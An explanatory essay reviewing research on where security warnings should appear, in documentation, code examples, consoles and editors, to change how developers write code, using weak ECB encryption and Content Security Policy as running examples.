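# Where safety warnings must appear to change developer behaviour

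## How a warning reaches a developer

Programmers build most software out of libraries, which are collections of functions that other people wrote. A program uses a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions the library makes available. Many libraries keep some functions that are dangerous in ordinary use, often because older systems still depend on them, and maintainers rely on warnings to steer programmers away from these functions. The warnings can appear in a security guide, on a reference page, in the function's name or in the output of a programmer's tools. Researchers on the subject borrow from older work on product labels and browser security, and much of their research examines which of these placements change the code that people write.

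A developer storing patients' answers to a yes-or-no medical question might encrypt each answer with AES, a standard cipher, using the Python library PyCryptodome and writing `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`. The second argument selects ECB (electronic codebook) mode, which encrypts each 16-byte block independently, so the same block under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Every "yes" in the table therefore has one ciphertext and every "no" has another. Anyone who obtains the table can sort the patients into two groups without the key, and knowing one patient's answer tells them which group is which. The blog post *How not to use symmetric encryption* (2011) describes the same leak in commands to a remote system, where a given command produces the same ciphertext each time it is sent.

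A program with weak encryption still decrypts its original data correctly and passes its tests. In *Listen to Developers!*, a study based on focus groups with 25 professional developers, Gorski, Acar and colleagues see this as the particular difficulty of weak encryption, because the program "superficially seems to work as intended". Since the program doesn't crash, someone has to warn the developer about the fault.

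### The channels

A warning's channel is the place where a developer encounters it. A security guide is the channel furthest from the call in the developer's code. For example, *Cryptography usage in Web Standards*, from the web standards consortium W3C, collects algorithms and advice on when and how to use them. Such a guide is useful to someone who already suspects that the choice of mode matters, but this developer doesn't suspect that.

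The ECB section of PyCryptodome's reference page, *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, has a warning box just above the function definition, with the advice that the mode "should not be used". A developer who copied a line of ECB code from a forum answer has no reason to open the page. Developers who do open it first see a code example that creates an AES cipher in the stronger CBC mode. The sections on four other modes have full examples of encryption and decryption, but the ECB section has none. People who copy from this page therefore avoid ECB even if they don't read the warning, but the opening example doesn't show what goes wrong if they later change `MODE_CBC` to `MODE_ECB`.

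A function's name appears wherever the function is used, so everyone who later reads that code sees it too. The name `MODE_ECB` sounds neutral to anyone who doesn't know the abbreviation. The maintainers of cryptography, another Python library, were blunter about the old cipher ARC4. According to their page *Decrepit Symmetric algorithms*, the cipher is in a module whose path contains the words `hazmat` and `decrepit`, and a developer has to type both to use it. PyCryptodome's maintainers made a smaller change. PyCrypto, the library theirs replaces, used ECB by default, but *Compatibility with PyCrypto* explains that developers must now request it explicitly. The request isn't a warning, but a colleague or a tool can find it in the code.

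An editor can underline the call as the developer types it. Tools that do this rely on static analysis, which checks a program's code for faults without running it. The static-analysis tool Semgrep has a rule that matches the text `Crypto.Cipher.ARC4.new(...)` and recommends AES instead. The rule would not flag the call in this example, which already uses AES.

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, can also print warnings, and in some languages a library's maintainers can mark a function so that the compiler flags every use of it. The Python call gets almost no warnings this way. Gorski and colleagues point out that compiler messages mostly concern the language's syntax, while a library's own messages appear only when the program runs. Those messages go to the console, the text window in which developers run their programs. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings,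 Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested console warnings with a modified version of PyCrypto that printed one whenever a program created a weak cipher, including ECB.

Code review comes last, when colleagues and automated checks examine a change before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *Encryption using ECB* documents one such check for Swift programs.

Channels also differ in how much text they can hold. Developers in the focus groups wanted a console warning to contain little more than a label such as "WARNING", a short title, the location in the code, a link and some colour. Most found the 2018 message, with its explanation and sample fix, far too long for a console, but several welcomed the same text in an editor, a build server's report or documentation. All 25 participants were men from the Cologne area. They were describing preferences, so their answers are a poor guide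 to what makes developers change their code, though a good one to what irritates them.

### Position and force

A centralized warning appears with others on a separate page, such as a security guide, while a contextual warning appears with the code, example or action it concerns. Writers of product manuals have long used a similar division. The 2023 edition of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard for manuals distinguishes "grouped" messages, which fill a part of the document devoted to safety, from "section" messages, which cover a whole section, and "embedded" messages, which belong to a particular step or sentence. The standard does not require any of them. PyCryptodome's ECB box would count as a section message. It is contextual for someone reading the reference entry, but it is outside the file the developer is editing, whereas an underline in the editor would appear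 on the relevant line of code.

The evidence for placing warnings close to a hazard comes first from physical products. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviewed two decades of studies and concluded that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in both time and space. In one experiment it cites, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were handling. For printed instructions, some studies favoured warnings before the instructions and others favoured warnings within them. Documentation is more like printed instructions than a file cabinet, so the 98% result is not good evidence that developers will notice a well-placed box on a reference page.

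Warnings differ in how forcefully they intervene, regardless of where they appear. An active warning interrupts the task until the person responds, while a passive one does not. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor places warnings on a scale from active to passive. The active end includes a Firefox feature that blocked a suspected phishing page until the user clicked to override it, and the passive end includes an icon that only changes colour. A sound or animation that attracts attention without blocking anything falls between them.

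Most of the channels described so far are passive by default. The developer can leave the underline in place, and the program keeps running after the console message. A team can make some of them active by setting a compiler to treat warnings as errors or by blocking a change until someone resolves the reviewer's comment. Centralized cautions can also be active, as when a company makes staff click through a security policy before installing a library. Cranor would reserve active warnings for severe hazards that the person can act on, because frequent interruptions over small risks may cause habituation, a weakening of response with repetition, so that people ignore warnings about serious risks too.

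### From delivery to action

The communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model breaks the path of a warning into stages. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to process it before any behaviour changes. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter set out a later version with six stages: delivery, attention (which must switch to the warning and stay there), comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. A block at any stage can stop the process. If 90% of the developers who reach each stage get through it, the share who act is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

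In the example, the warning doesn't reach the developer if they never open the reference entry, or if the static-analysis rule covers ARC4 but not ECB. Sometimes no warning exists. Gorski and colleagues found that PyCrypto's documentation included a warning about XOR, a weak cipher, but none about ECB mode, the library's default.

Developers may miss a warning even when the console prints it, because it can scroll past among hundreds of others. One focus-group participant described a project of about 130,000 lines that raised a couple of thousand warnings, and another spoke of output so crowded that the one important point disappears. Developers may also notice a message's coloured label and move on without reading the rest.

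The text has to make sense to the developers who do read it. Wogalter and colleagues list four parts of an effective warning: a signal word, the hazard, its consequences and an instruction for avoiding it. PyCryptodome's box has a signal word and an instruction not to use ECB. It describes the hazard as semantic insecurity and correlation between blocks, terms that mean little to a developer without training in cryptography. It omits the consequence for the patients and the name of a safer mode.

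A developer may understand the message but doubt that it applies, for example because the table sits on an internal server or the same code has run for years without trouble. Cranor notes that false positives, reports of problems that cannot occur, make people less likely to take later warnings seriously, and that experts are prone to second-guess a warning and wrongly conclude that the risk is small. Several focus-group participants doubted that a library could recommend the right replacement, since it has no information about why the developer chose the weak cipher.

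Deadlines weaken developers' motivation to act on warnings. "Warnings can be ignored at first," one participant said, and another would finish the main task and perhaps come back to the warning later. But ignoring a warning is sometimes the correct decision. A developer who must exchange data with an old system that accepts only ECB has no better option at the time, and it is a mistake for a study to count that choice as a failure.

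A developer who acts on the warning can still get the fix wrong. The developer might switch to CBC, which mixes a starting value into the first block, but supply sixteen zeros every time because a constant is easy to store. Identical answers then produce identical ciphertext again, so the leak returns. Cranor uses the designer Don Norman's term "gulf of evaluation" for cases in which people cannot tell whether their action had the intended effect. This is especially hard to tell with encryption because the output looks like noise whether or not the fix worked.

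Cranor uses the stages as a checklist and cautions against reading them as a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others. The stages still help predict what moving a warning can achieve. A warning at the call site is more likely to reach developers and get their attention, and it helps comprehension a little by identifying the line at fault. But it gives a sceptical or hurried developer no new reason to comply.

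### What studies measure

Researchers have tested warnings at different points on the way to the developer, and the results are easy to confuse because each outcome is counted in a different unit.

| Outcome | What researchers count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find | How long a person takes to locate the advice | Whether the person uses it |
| Recall | The share of people who remember the warning afterwards | Whether they acted on it |
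| Adherence rate | The share of people shown a warning who do what it advises | What happens to those who never saw it |
| Fix rate | The share of reported problems that developers resolve | Problems that nobody reported |
| Security of the finished code | The share of solutions without the weaknesses the researchers look for | Which stage made the difference |

In *I just looked for the solution!*, an eye-tracking study of documentation, Gorski, Möller and colleagues (2021) separately recorded how quickly developers found security advice and whether their solutions were secure. Placing advice well can help developers find it faster without making it easier to carry out.

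The other measures differed widely in the PyCrypto experiment, which had a small sample. Participants noticed all 11 warnings and made their code secure after 8 of them, an adherence rate of 73%. They ignored two and tried to suppress one. Only 50.7% of all solutions written with the modified library were secure, largely because the warning appeared in just 11 of 22 insecure cases. The warning therefore improved the code as a whole less than the adherence rate alone suggests.

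People can also follow a warning without understanding it. Gorski and colleagues cite work on Google's Chrome browser in which a redesign made many more people heed a security warning but did not significantly improve their understanding of it. The advice itself can be incomplete. GitHub's page on ECB recommends switching to a mode such as CBC, but PyCryptodome's documentation notes that CBC protects only the secrecy of data, not its integrity. A developer who follows GitHub's advice exactly hides the patients' answers but still cannot detect whether someone has altered them.

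Fix rates can mislead because they depend on what a tool reports. A checker that looked only for ARC4 could have a 100% fix rate while every ECB call stayed in the code. A checker with many false positives would have a low fix rate even if developers fixed every real fault and left only the false positives alone.

Wogalter and colleagues say the ideal test of a warning is whether people comply with it in real surroundings. They accept recall and stated intentions as substitutes because compliance trials are expensive and can endanger participants. Studies of programmers avoid most of the danger and, unlike studies of ladders and pesticides, leave finished code that researchers can inspect line by line.

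## Security advice in three places in the Google Maps documentation

People who open the documentation of a mapping library usually just want a map, so they are less likely to expect a security warning than readers of PyCryptodome's documentation, who know they are dealing with encryption. For *I just looked for the solution!*, Gorski, Möller, Wiefling and Lo Iacono added security advice in three ways to Google's official documentation for its Maps JavaScript API, which web developers use to put maps on their pages. The advice concerned Content Security Policy, a protection that applies to the whole web page and that a developer can leave out without affecting the map.

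### What a Content Security Policy does

Suppose a bookshop's website shows a map of its branches and customer reviews on the same page. An attacker submits a review containing a `<script>` element, and the site publishes it without removing the code. Every visitor's browser then runs the script as if it were the shop's own, so the script can read what visitors type or place orders in their names. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

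A Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage through a list of rules that the server sends with the page and the browser enforces. The `script-src` rule sets which scripts may run. Google's *Content Security Policy Guide* recommends a strict CSP for pages with maps. For each visit, the server picks a nonce, a random value used only once, and puts it in the policy and in the tags of the page's legitimate scripts. The browser runs a script in the page only if its tag has the matching value. The attacker wrote the review before the server picked the nonce, so the browser blocks the attacker's script.

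Adding the map makes the policy longer because Google's script loads more scripts, images, fonts and data. Google's sample policy has seven rules. The first includes the keyword `'strict-dynamic'`, which lets a script that already has the nonce load others. Most of the remaining rules list places the browser may fetch resources from, such as `*.googleapis.com`.

The same guide's second sample is an allowlist policy, which permits scripts according to the domain they come from. It also contains `'unsafe-inline'`, a keyword that permits any script written directly into the page. The bookshop's map would work under this policy, but the script in the review would also run. Google recommends the strict version over the allowlist, though a hurried developer could copy either and see the same map.

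Developers get very uneven feedback. If the bookshop has no policy, the map appears at once and nothing prompts the developer to think about XSS. If the shop already has a policy that leaves out Google's domains, the map fails and the browser's console reports a violation. Google advises developers to fine-tune the sample until no violations remain. That is reasonable advice for someone who understands each rule, but a developer can also remove every violation by permitting everything. *12 Angry Developers*, by Roth, Gröber and colleagues, examined 12 developers' struggles with CSP and cited research showing that attackers can bypass the vast majority of policies in use.

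### The experiment

Gorski, Möller and their co-authors chose CSP because the documentation of JavaScript libraries did not explain how to add or adapt a policy. They recruited 49 people for a laboratory study and divided them into groups that used different versions of the Maps documentation. Separate groups were the safer design because anyone who had found the advice in one version would have known to look for it in the next. An eye tracker recorded where on the page each participant looked, which helps to distinguish people who read a passage from those who only had it on the screen.

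Participants mostly skimmed the page, concentrating on the parts with code examples and looking for a quick solution to their programming task. The position of the CSP examples had a statistically significant effect on how long they took to find the security information. The decisive factor was how close those examples were to the code examples for getting a map to work.

This result refines the distinction between contextual and centralized cautions. A documentation page can cover the right function but place its security advice where someone looking for map code reaches it late. For a reader who moves from one code block to the next, the advice's distance from the block they intend to copy is what counts.

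The Google Maps study also found that examples significantly helped participants write secure policies. This effect is separate from that of placing the CSP example beside the map example, which helped participants find it sooner.

The effect on search time could still matter a great deal for security outside the laboratory, because developers stop reading when their program works. A developer who gets the map running after ten minutes and then closes the documentation would see advice that takes three minutes to find, but would miss advice that takes fifteen and leave the page without a policy. This is a plausible guess about ordinary work, but the experiment measured how long people took to find the advice, not how many would have given up.

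The groups were also small. With 49 people divided among three versions, each group had about 16 at most, which is enough to detect a large difference but too few to estimate its size precisely. All 49 worked with one library and one kind of security advice.

Participants also needed information that none of the added material could supply. For example, the sample page in Google's current guide has the placeholder `{script value}` for the nonce, which the developer's server must replace with a new value on every visit. How to do that depends on the server's programming language and framework, which the documentation's writers can't know. A developer who replaces the placeholder with a fixed value such as `abc123` gets a working map but almost no protection, because an attacker can read the value in the page's source and include it in the next malicious review. The developer who gave CBC mode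 sixteen zeros as its starting value made the same kind of mistake.

### How developers read documentation

Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert saw similar skimming in tasks unrelated to security. In spring 2016, they observed 11 developers using an API that lets web shops order shipping labels and parcel pickups. None had used the API before. They had up to 70 minutes for five tasks, which involved assembling requests to the shipping service but no programming. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and timed how long each part of the documentation was open.

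| Where participants spent their time | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Worked examples ("Samples" and "Recipes") | 20.7% |
| API reference | 18.4% |
| "Concepts" page | 7.9% |
| Welcome and integrations pages | 2.0% |
| Outside the documentation, in the tools for sending requests | 51.1% |

The Concepts page is the nearest equivalent here to a security guide, since it contained background that applied to many tasks but was not enough to complete any of them. Developers spent an average of 7.9% of their reading time on it. Five of the 11 spent less than 6%, including two who never opened the page, and the other six spent between 12.5% and 48.7%.

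Neither working style nor years of experience predicted whether developers used the Concepts page, which holds background material. Meng and colleagues identified four participants as systematic, meaning that they explored the API before starting and read the relevant sections closely, and four as opportunistic, meaning that they started at once and searched for whatever they needed. Two of the systematic developers almost entirely ignored the Concepts page, while two of the opportunistic ones used it heavily. A maintainer who puts a caution on a background page therefore can't count on careful developers to find it.

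Both groups used code examples. Systematic developers began every task with a clean example from the documentation. Opportunistic developers modified an example until it worked for the first task, then started the next task from their own solution. The first example therefore matters more for them than later ones. If it had lacked a security setting, the omission could have spread through everything they built afterwards, and they would have had little reason to return to the page and see a warning.

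Participants also had trouble working out where to look, because the documentation was organised by type of content and they usually didn't know whether a fact would be under Concepts, the API reference or the examples. Several times a developer remembered seeing useful information during an earlier task but struggled to find it again. A security section adds another category to guess at. Someone wondering whether a map needs a special policy might reasonably look under maps, setup or security.

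Meng and colleagues recommend organising documentation by what the API does and explaining concepts next to the tasks that require them. They expected that this would not be enough for opportunistic developers, who tend to skip the text and go straight to the code. They therefore suggest giving critical information both in the text and in a comment inside the example, but they did not test whether this repetition works. In the Google Maps study, developers found advice sooner when it was near the functional code, which supports placing information close to where developers need it. Neither study shows that developers obey a comment once they have copied it.

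Eleven people are too few for statistical tests, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and participants who know that researchers are watching may read more than usual. The 49% figure for time spent in the documentation also applies only to people using an API for the first time. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research by Lethbridge, Singer and Forward in which software engineers estimated that they spent about 40% of their time reading documentation, but only 3% of the events the researchers logged involved documentation. If most reading happens at the start, a caution that maintainers add later will miss many developers who already use the function.

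### Copied code

Developers start from examples, so the security of their code depends partly on which examples they find. In *Usability and Security Effects of Code Examples on Crypto APIs*, Mindermann and Wagner (2018) tested CryptoExamples, a website that offers short, complete and secure examples of encryption code. They asked 58 students to add symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, to a Java program. Students who used the website were 73% more effective at the task, and their code contained 66% fewer possible vulnerabilities. These figures are relative, so if the other students' programs had averaged three possible vulnerabilities each, the website users' programs would have averaged about one.

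CryptoExamples is a separate site, as far from the developer's own code as any security guide. Good examples evidently help even there, provided that people reach them. Researchers can easily send participants to a site in an experiment, but getting the general public to visit is much harder. This fits the distinction in the Google Maps results between finding the advice and carrying it out.

Outside experiments, developers often get their examples from other sources. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) studied the consequences for Android apps. They first surveyed 295 developers with apps in Google's store about how they solve security problems. Then they brought 54 Android developers, including students and professionals, into a laboratory to write code that affected security and privacy, under time pressure. One group could consult anything, while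 each of the other three could use only one source: the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the official Android documentation, or books.

Participants with only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those with the official documentation or books, but significantly more code that worked than those with the official documentation. Of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, only 25% were helpful for the assigned tasks and 17%, or about 24 threads, contained secure code.

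This experiment varied the whole source of information, so it can't isolate the effect of position. Stack Overflow and the Android documentation also differ in accuracy, format and how directly they answer a question. The results do show why a developer with a deadline might leave the official documentation even though it leads to safer code. A program that doesn't run is much easier to notice than a missing security feature. If the main map example includes a correct CSP, developers don't have to choose between working code and safer code, because one block gives them both the map and the protection.

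To see whether the laboratory tasks resembled real work, Acar and colleagues also ran a static analysis of 200,000 randomly chosen apps from Google's store. They found that 93.6% used at least one of the API calls that participants had used, and many contained the same security errors. But we can't tell from an error in an app where its developer learned it. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues came closer to tracing the copying in *Stack overflow considered harmful?* (2017). They searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow and found it in 15.4% of them. Of the apps with such code, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet.

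To reach developers who copy code from a forum, maintainers need to show security advice closer to the developers' own code. They could show it at run time, as Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues did in PyCrypto, or mark the code in the editor.

### Usage rules at the call site

Uri Dekel and James Herbsleb tried using the code editor to alert developers to what they call directives, the rules and caveats in a function's documentation that anyone who calls the function has to know. For example, Java's standard interface for messaging between programs creates a new connection in a stopped state, and no messages arrive until the program calls `start()`. The documentation explains this, but the call that opens a connection looks ordinary, so a developer reading the code has no particular reason to look it up.

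Their tool, eMoose, highlights calls to functions that have such directives. In a controlled laboratory study, people who had eMoose were more successful at fixing bugs in fragments of code than those who did not. The rules were already in the documentation, but eMoose signalled their existence at the call site, the line of code where a developer uses the function.

Dekel and Herbsleb (2009) then reviewed the study's videos to find out why the tool had helped. They start from the fact that nobody can thoroughly investigate every call in a program. Looking up all the calls in a fragment with 20 of them, at half a minute each, takes ten minutes, and most of the entries will contain nothing surprising. Dekel and Herbsleb suggest that information foraging theory explains what people do instead. According to this theory, readers behave somewhat like animals looking for food, using small cues to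 judge whether a source is likely to be worth the effort and skipping those that look poor. Unmarked calls all look alike, so highlighting one gives readers a reason to look it up.

The same account fits the skimming in the Google Maps study. For developers who need a map, a block of map code is a much stronger cue than a heading about security. They are more likely to notice a CSP example beside the map code because they are already looking there.

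The Maps documentation gave developers advice to read and copy, whereas the eMoose highlight only marked calls whose documentation was worth opening. The highlight's success suggests that a short, well-placed pointer can be enough and that the full explanation may stay where it is. But highlighting helps developers choose what to read only while most calls are unmarked. If a tool flagged 18 of the 20 calls, developers would again have to check nearly all of them. Someone also has to decide which sentences in the documentation count as directives. And the eMoose participants were looking for bugs in code they had been given, so they had more reason to follow up a highlight than a developer whose program already seems to work.

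### The case for a central security page

A central page is still useful for CSP, because a policy applies to an entire web page. The bookshop's page may also contain a payment form and a video player, and its single policy has to work for all of them. A comment beside the map code can explain what the map needs, but it is a poor place to discuss how the rules interact, why the nonce must change, or when to choose a strict policy over an allowlist.

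A single page would also be easier to maintain. The domains that Google Maps uses change over time, and Google tells developers with allowlist policies to keep checking its list of domains and its release notes. Google also required all websites to include `googleapis.com` in their policies by the second quarter of 2023. The company could announce such a change by editing one page. If 40 map examples each had their own copy of the policy, Google's writers would have to correct all 40, and developers would keep copying any the writers missed. An outdated policy next to an example could do more harm than no policy, because its position makes people trust it.

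A central page also suits people who are not writing the code. Someone reviewing the bookshop's site before launch wants a full list of what to check, and would have to gather it piece by piece if the advice existed only in comments throughout the documentation. Participants in the studies above were writing programs, assembling requests or fixing bugs, mostly under time pressure. None were auditing a finished site, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether reviewers use security guides.

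Google's guide works well for developers whose existing policy blocks the map. They see an error in the browser's console that contains the words "Content Security Policy", and searching for those words together with "Google Maps" is likely to lead them to the guide. Its complete sample page includes both a map and a policy, so the functional example and the security example are side by side, as the Google Maps study would recommend. Developers without any policy are the most exposed to XSS, but they get no error, so they never learn the search term.

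The experiments are therefore evidence against relying on a central page alone. They are compatible with keeping that page and repeating its most important advice where developers copy code, which is close to Meng and colleagues' recommendation of deliberate repetition. To make the copies easier to maintain, many documentation systems let writers keep a passage in one file and insert it automatically on every page that needs it, so one edit updates them all. This works for a standard policy or a one-line caution with a link to the guide, and writers documenting AI agent libraries could do the same with their own cautions.

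A link is easier to maintain than a full example, but the developer has to notice it, decide to follow it, read a second page and then adapt what is there. A developer who copies a map example that already includes a sound policy skips most of those steps. When nearly every user of a function needs a setting, it is safer to include the setting in the example and explain it on the central page.

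## A console warning for weak encryption in PyCrypto

Gorski and colleagues built their warning into PyCrypto because developers who never open a library's documentation still have to run their code.

### Mistakes with PyCrypto

They chose PyCrypto because an earlier comparison had shown how easily developers misuse it. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues asked 256 Python developers to complete short encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Of the 41 who did the symmetric tasks with PyCrypto, 17 encrypted the text with a weak algorithm, 23 used a weak mode and 29 used a fixed or empty starting value. Nobody who used Keyczar, PyNaCl or cryptography made any of these mistakes in those tasks, largely because developers don't have to choose these settings in those libraries.

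Developers using the cryptography library did much worse on asymmetric tasks, in which one key encrypts and another decrypts. These tasks required a module called `hazmat`, and its alarming name did not keep their code secure. The name had little chance to help, though, because one of the tasks was validating certificates, and nobody did that securely with any library.

PyCrypto's own documentation included examples in ECB mode. All 11 participants who protected their key file with a weak cipher chose DES, an old standard, and nine of them mentioned blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. Across all the libraries, developers wrongly believed that 78 of 396 solutions (19.7%) were secure. Acar and colleagues suggested that existing libraries could warn about insecure parameters when a program compiles or runs, and the 2018 experiment tested warnings at run time.

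### How the patched library works

Suppose the developer with the table of patients' answers runs a script that has `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` on line 12. The modified PyCrypto intercepts the call and identifies ECB as a weak choice. It then runs an extra function that uses Python's `inspect` module to read the stack frame, the record Python keeps of a function call in progress. The function gets the file name, the line number and the name of the calling method from the frame and puts them into a message, which Python's logging system prints in the console.

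The message has seven parts. It opens with a flashing red symbol and the word "WARNING", followed by a sentence naming the weak choice and then the file, line number and offending code. The fourth part describes the consequence, which for the cipher ARC4 is that the data may lose its confidentiality. The last three parts are a secure replacement, an instruction for silencing this warning in future runs, and links to background reading. Unlike PyCryptodome's box on ECB, the message has all four elements that Wogalter and colleagues recommend.

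For weak encryption, the patch suggests switching to AES in counter (CTR) mode. This mode encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the data, so two patients' "yes" answers have different ciphertexts as long as the program never reuses a counter value with the same key. The patch also warns about old hash functions such as MD5, which reduce data to a short fingerprint, and recommends SHA-512 instead.

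A warning inside the library works with any editor or console, and developers receive it through an ordinary update without installing another tool. But it appears only when the program runs the line that uses weak encryption. If the program runs that line only to produce an annual report, the developer may not see the warning for a year.

Gorski and colleagues argue that their warning cannot produce false positives, since a weak cipher is weak even when a developer chooses it for compatibility with an old system. This is convincing for ciphers but less so for hash functions. A program might use MD5 only to check whether a file was damaged during copying, where no attacker is involved. The patch would print the same warning, because the library has no information about what the hash is for.

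### The experiment

The researchers emailed 38,533 contributors to public Python projects and advertised in developer forums. They offered no payment and did not mention security in the invitation. The final sample had 53 people, almost all of them professionals, with an average of 15.8 years' experience in software development.

Participants worked in a browser and had two tasks, in random order. One was to generate an encryption key and store it in a password-protected file, and the other was to encrypt some text. The researchers randomly gave them either the original PyCrypto or the patched version, without telling the second group about the patch. Both groups read that the code was for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places, whose devices might be confiscated and hacked. This probably made participants more careful about security than they would be in their ordinary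 work.

To isolate the warning's effect, Gorski and colleagues compared tasks in which it appeared with control-group tasks in which participants made the same kind of weak choice but got no warning.

| | Secure in the end | Insecure in the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning appeared | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Comparable weak choice, no warning | 1 | 21 | 22 |

The 73% in the first row (8 of 11) is a share of tasks, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of participants. Each participant had two tasks. In the control group, 1 of 22 tasks (about 5%) became secure.

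The odds of a secure result were 8 to 3 with the warning and 1 to 21 without it, so the odds ratio is (8 × 21) / (3 × 1) = 56. The percentage of secure results was 16 times as high with the warning, not 56 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds ratio is also very sensitive to single cases. If one more unwarned task had been secure, it would have been (8 × 20) / (3 × 2), or about 27.

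Chance is still a poor explanation for the difference. If the warning had no effect, the probability of counts at least this lopsided would be about 1 in 10,000 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this one. However, the test treats every task as independent, although one person could contribute two. The researchers first tried a regression model that allowed for this, but they had too little data for a useful estimate. The model gave an odds ratio of 4.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 492.

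The paper's counts are also inconsistent. According to the text, the warning covered 24 insecure solutions across both groups. Subtracting the 11 that triggered it leaves 13 for the control group, not 22. With 13 control tasks, one of them secure, the odds ratio would be 32. That is still a large effect, so the discrepancy affects the odds ratio of 56 but not the conclusion that the warning helped.

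### What warned developers did

In three of the eight repaired tasks, participants used the suggested code unchanged. In the other five, they switched to AES but chose CBC mode instead of CTR. Two of the participants who chose CBC in the encryption task seemed to have had trouble running the suggested code. So the suggested code was less useful than its designers had hoped, and most repairs came from developers who learned what was wrong and found another secure option.

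The warning also seems to have corrected some false confidence. In the encryption task, everyone who saw it judged the security of their own solution correctly, whereas 66% of judgements were correct in comparable control cases. But in the storage task, 73% of the patched group's judgements were correct, compared with 100% in the control group. Some developers may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that their code was secure, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

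The researchers had worried that the message would annoy people. They found no significant difference in how usable the two groups thought the library was, or in how often their programs worked. But each participant was seeing the warning for the first time, and Gorski and colleagues left the study of habituation to a later field experiment.

In the patched group, 90 of 115 starters dropped out (78%), compared with 34 of 62 in the control group (55%). Warnings can't explain much of this, since only five of the 90 had seen one, and most people who abandoned the programming tasks had not typed anything. But because the losses were uneven, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the warning. If the five dropouts who saw a warning were included, and each had one warned task and left it insecure, the adherence rate would be 8 of 16, or 50%. The sample was also self-selected from the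 start, since it consisted of people willing to do an unpaid programming exercise for strangers.

### Insecure code that triggered no warning

In the patched group, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% in the control group. The patch missed half of the patched group's insecure cases.

One gap in the patch was that it did not warn about fixed starting values. These were the most common error in the encryption task across the study, with 11 cases, compared with 10 of weak algorithms and nine of weak modes. A developer could therefore follow the advice to stop using ECB, supply the same starting value every time, and see no warning.

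In the storage task, the patch could detect a weak function but not what the developer was using it for. To turn a password into an encryption key safely, a program should use a key derivation function, which repeats a calculation thousands of times to slow down anyone guessing passwords. Sixteen solutions did not use one. Hashing the password once with MD5 would have triggered a warning that advised using SHA-512, but SHA-512 is also fast to compute, so switching to it would not have solved the problem.

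Four participants in the patched group used asymmetric encryption, which the warnings did not cover. The patch could be extended to more functions, and a fixed starting value would be fairly easy to detect if it were all zeros. Missing steps are harder to detect because a library can only intercept calls that a program makes. PyCrypto cannot warn a developer who stores a key in a plain file without calling the library.

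### What developers wanted in a console message

Gorski and colleagues had based their 2018 warning on guidelines for warning ordinary computer users, as none existed for developers. In 2019 they held four focus groups, with 25 developers in all, to see whether those guidelines suited a console. Participants listed and rated useful information, then drew their own warning, before seeing the 2018 design.

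Twenty-three participants made a drawing. The 2018 message contains all five elements they favoured, but they found its other parts less useful in a console.

| Part of the 2018 message | Participants' view of it in a console |
|---|---|
| "WARNING" label in red | 17 drew a label and 20 used colour, but many expected yellow or orange |
| Title naming the weak choice | In all 23 drawings |
| File, line number and code | Location in most drawings, ideally clickable |
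| Consequences | Better in an editor, a report or documentation |
| Secure replacement | Only 6 drew an alternative; most opposed code examples |
| Instruction for silencing the warning | Useful, but better in documentation |
| Links to background | 19 drew a link, and some wanted it nearer the top |

Participants objected to red because developers associate it with errors. One called the 2018 message "a warning that wants to be an error". The difference mattered to participants because only an error stops the program.

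The developers wanted to be able to silence the warning when an old system dictated the cipher. But several thought that printing the instruction for silencing it in the console would make it too easy to copy without considering the risk. One had turned off a single warning on his own machine and accidentally hidden two others. Another objected to storing the setting in shared code, where it would hide the message from the whole team.

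Participants had similar worries about code examples, pointing out that a snippet in a warning can become outdated. One had proposed including examples, then changed his mind because he thought he would paste the solution without thinking.

Gorski and colleagues concluded that only two of the six goals in the guidelines for ordinary users, conciseness with accuracy and a consistent layout, carry over directly to console messages. The others fit only partly. A browser warning has to explain the risk and offer a choice on one screen to someone who may not understand technical terms. Developers, however, understand file names and line numbers, can get the explanation elsewhere, and need the console for other messages.

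The experiment tested only the long message, so nobody has shown that the shorter design works better. A short message would be easier to notice among other output, but developers would have to follow a link to learn the consequence or find a replacement. Length might also have its own effect, as one participant first thought the 2018 message had too much text, then reasoned that so much text must mean something bad. An experiment comparing both versions in a crowded console could show which works better.

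Nineteen of the 25 said they would put a security warning in a cryptographic library of their own. Some preferred to deprecate the weak function (mark it for eventual removal), but others objected that people with old systems then couldn't update the library.

### The same kind of advice in an editor

A warning in the editor can reach developers before they run their code. *A Stitch in Time* (Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, 2017) tested FixDroid, a plugin for Android Studio, the standard editor for Android apps. FixDroid checks code as the developer types and covers 13 security mistakes, including ECB mode, constant keys and fixed starting values. Developers can point at a flagged line to see an explanation, and for some mistakes they can replace the code with one click.

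Android Studio's existing checker, Android Lint, highlighted some of these mistakes, but it highlighted security problems in the same way as other faults and offered no automatic fix for them. When three developers tried an early version of Nguyen and colleagues' FixDroid that relied on highlighting alone, none of them noticed the highlighting, even though the relevant lines were in front of them. The researchers then added a warning icon beside the line number. In a pilot study, all nine participants noticed the icon, but only three noticed the highlighting.

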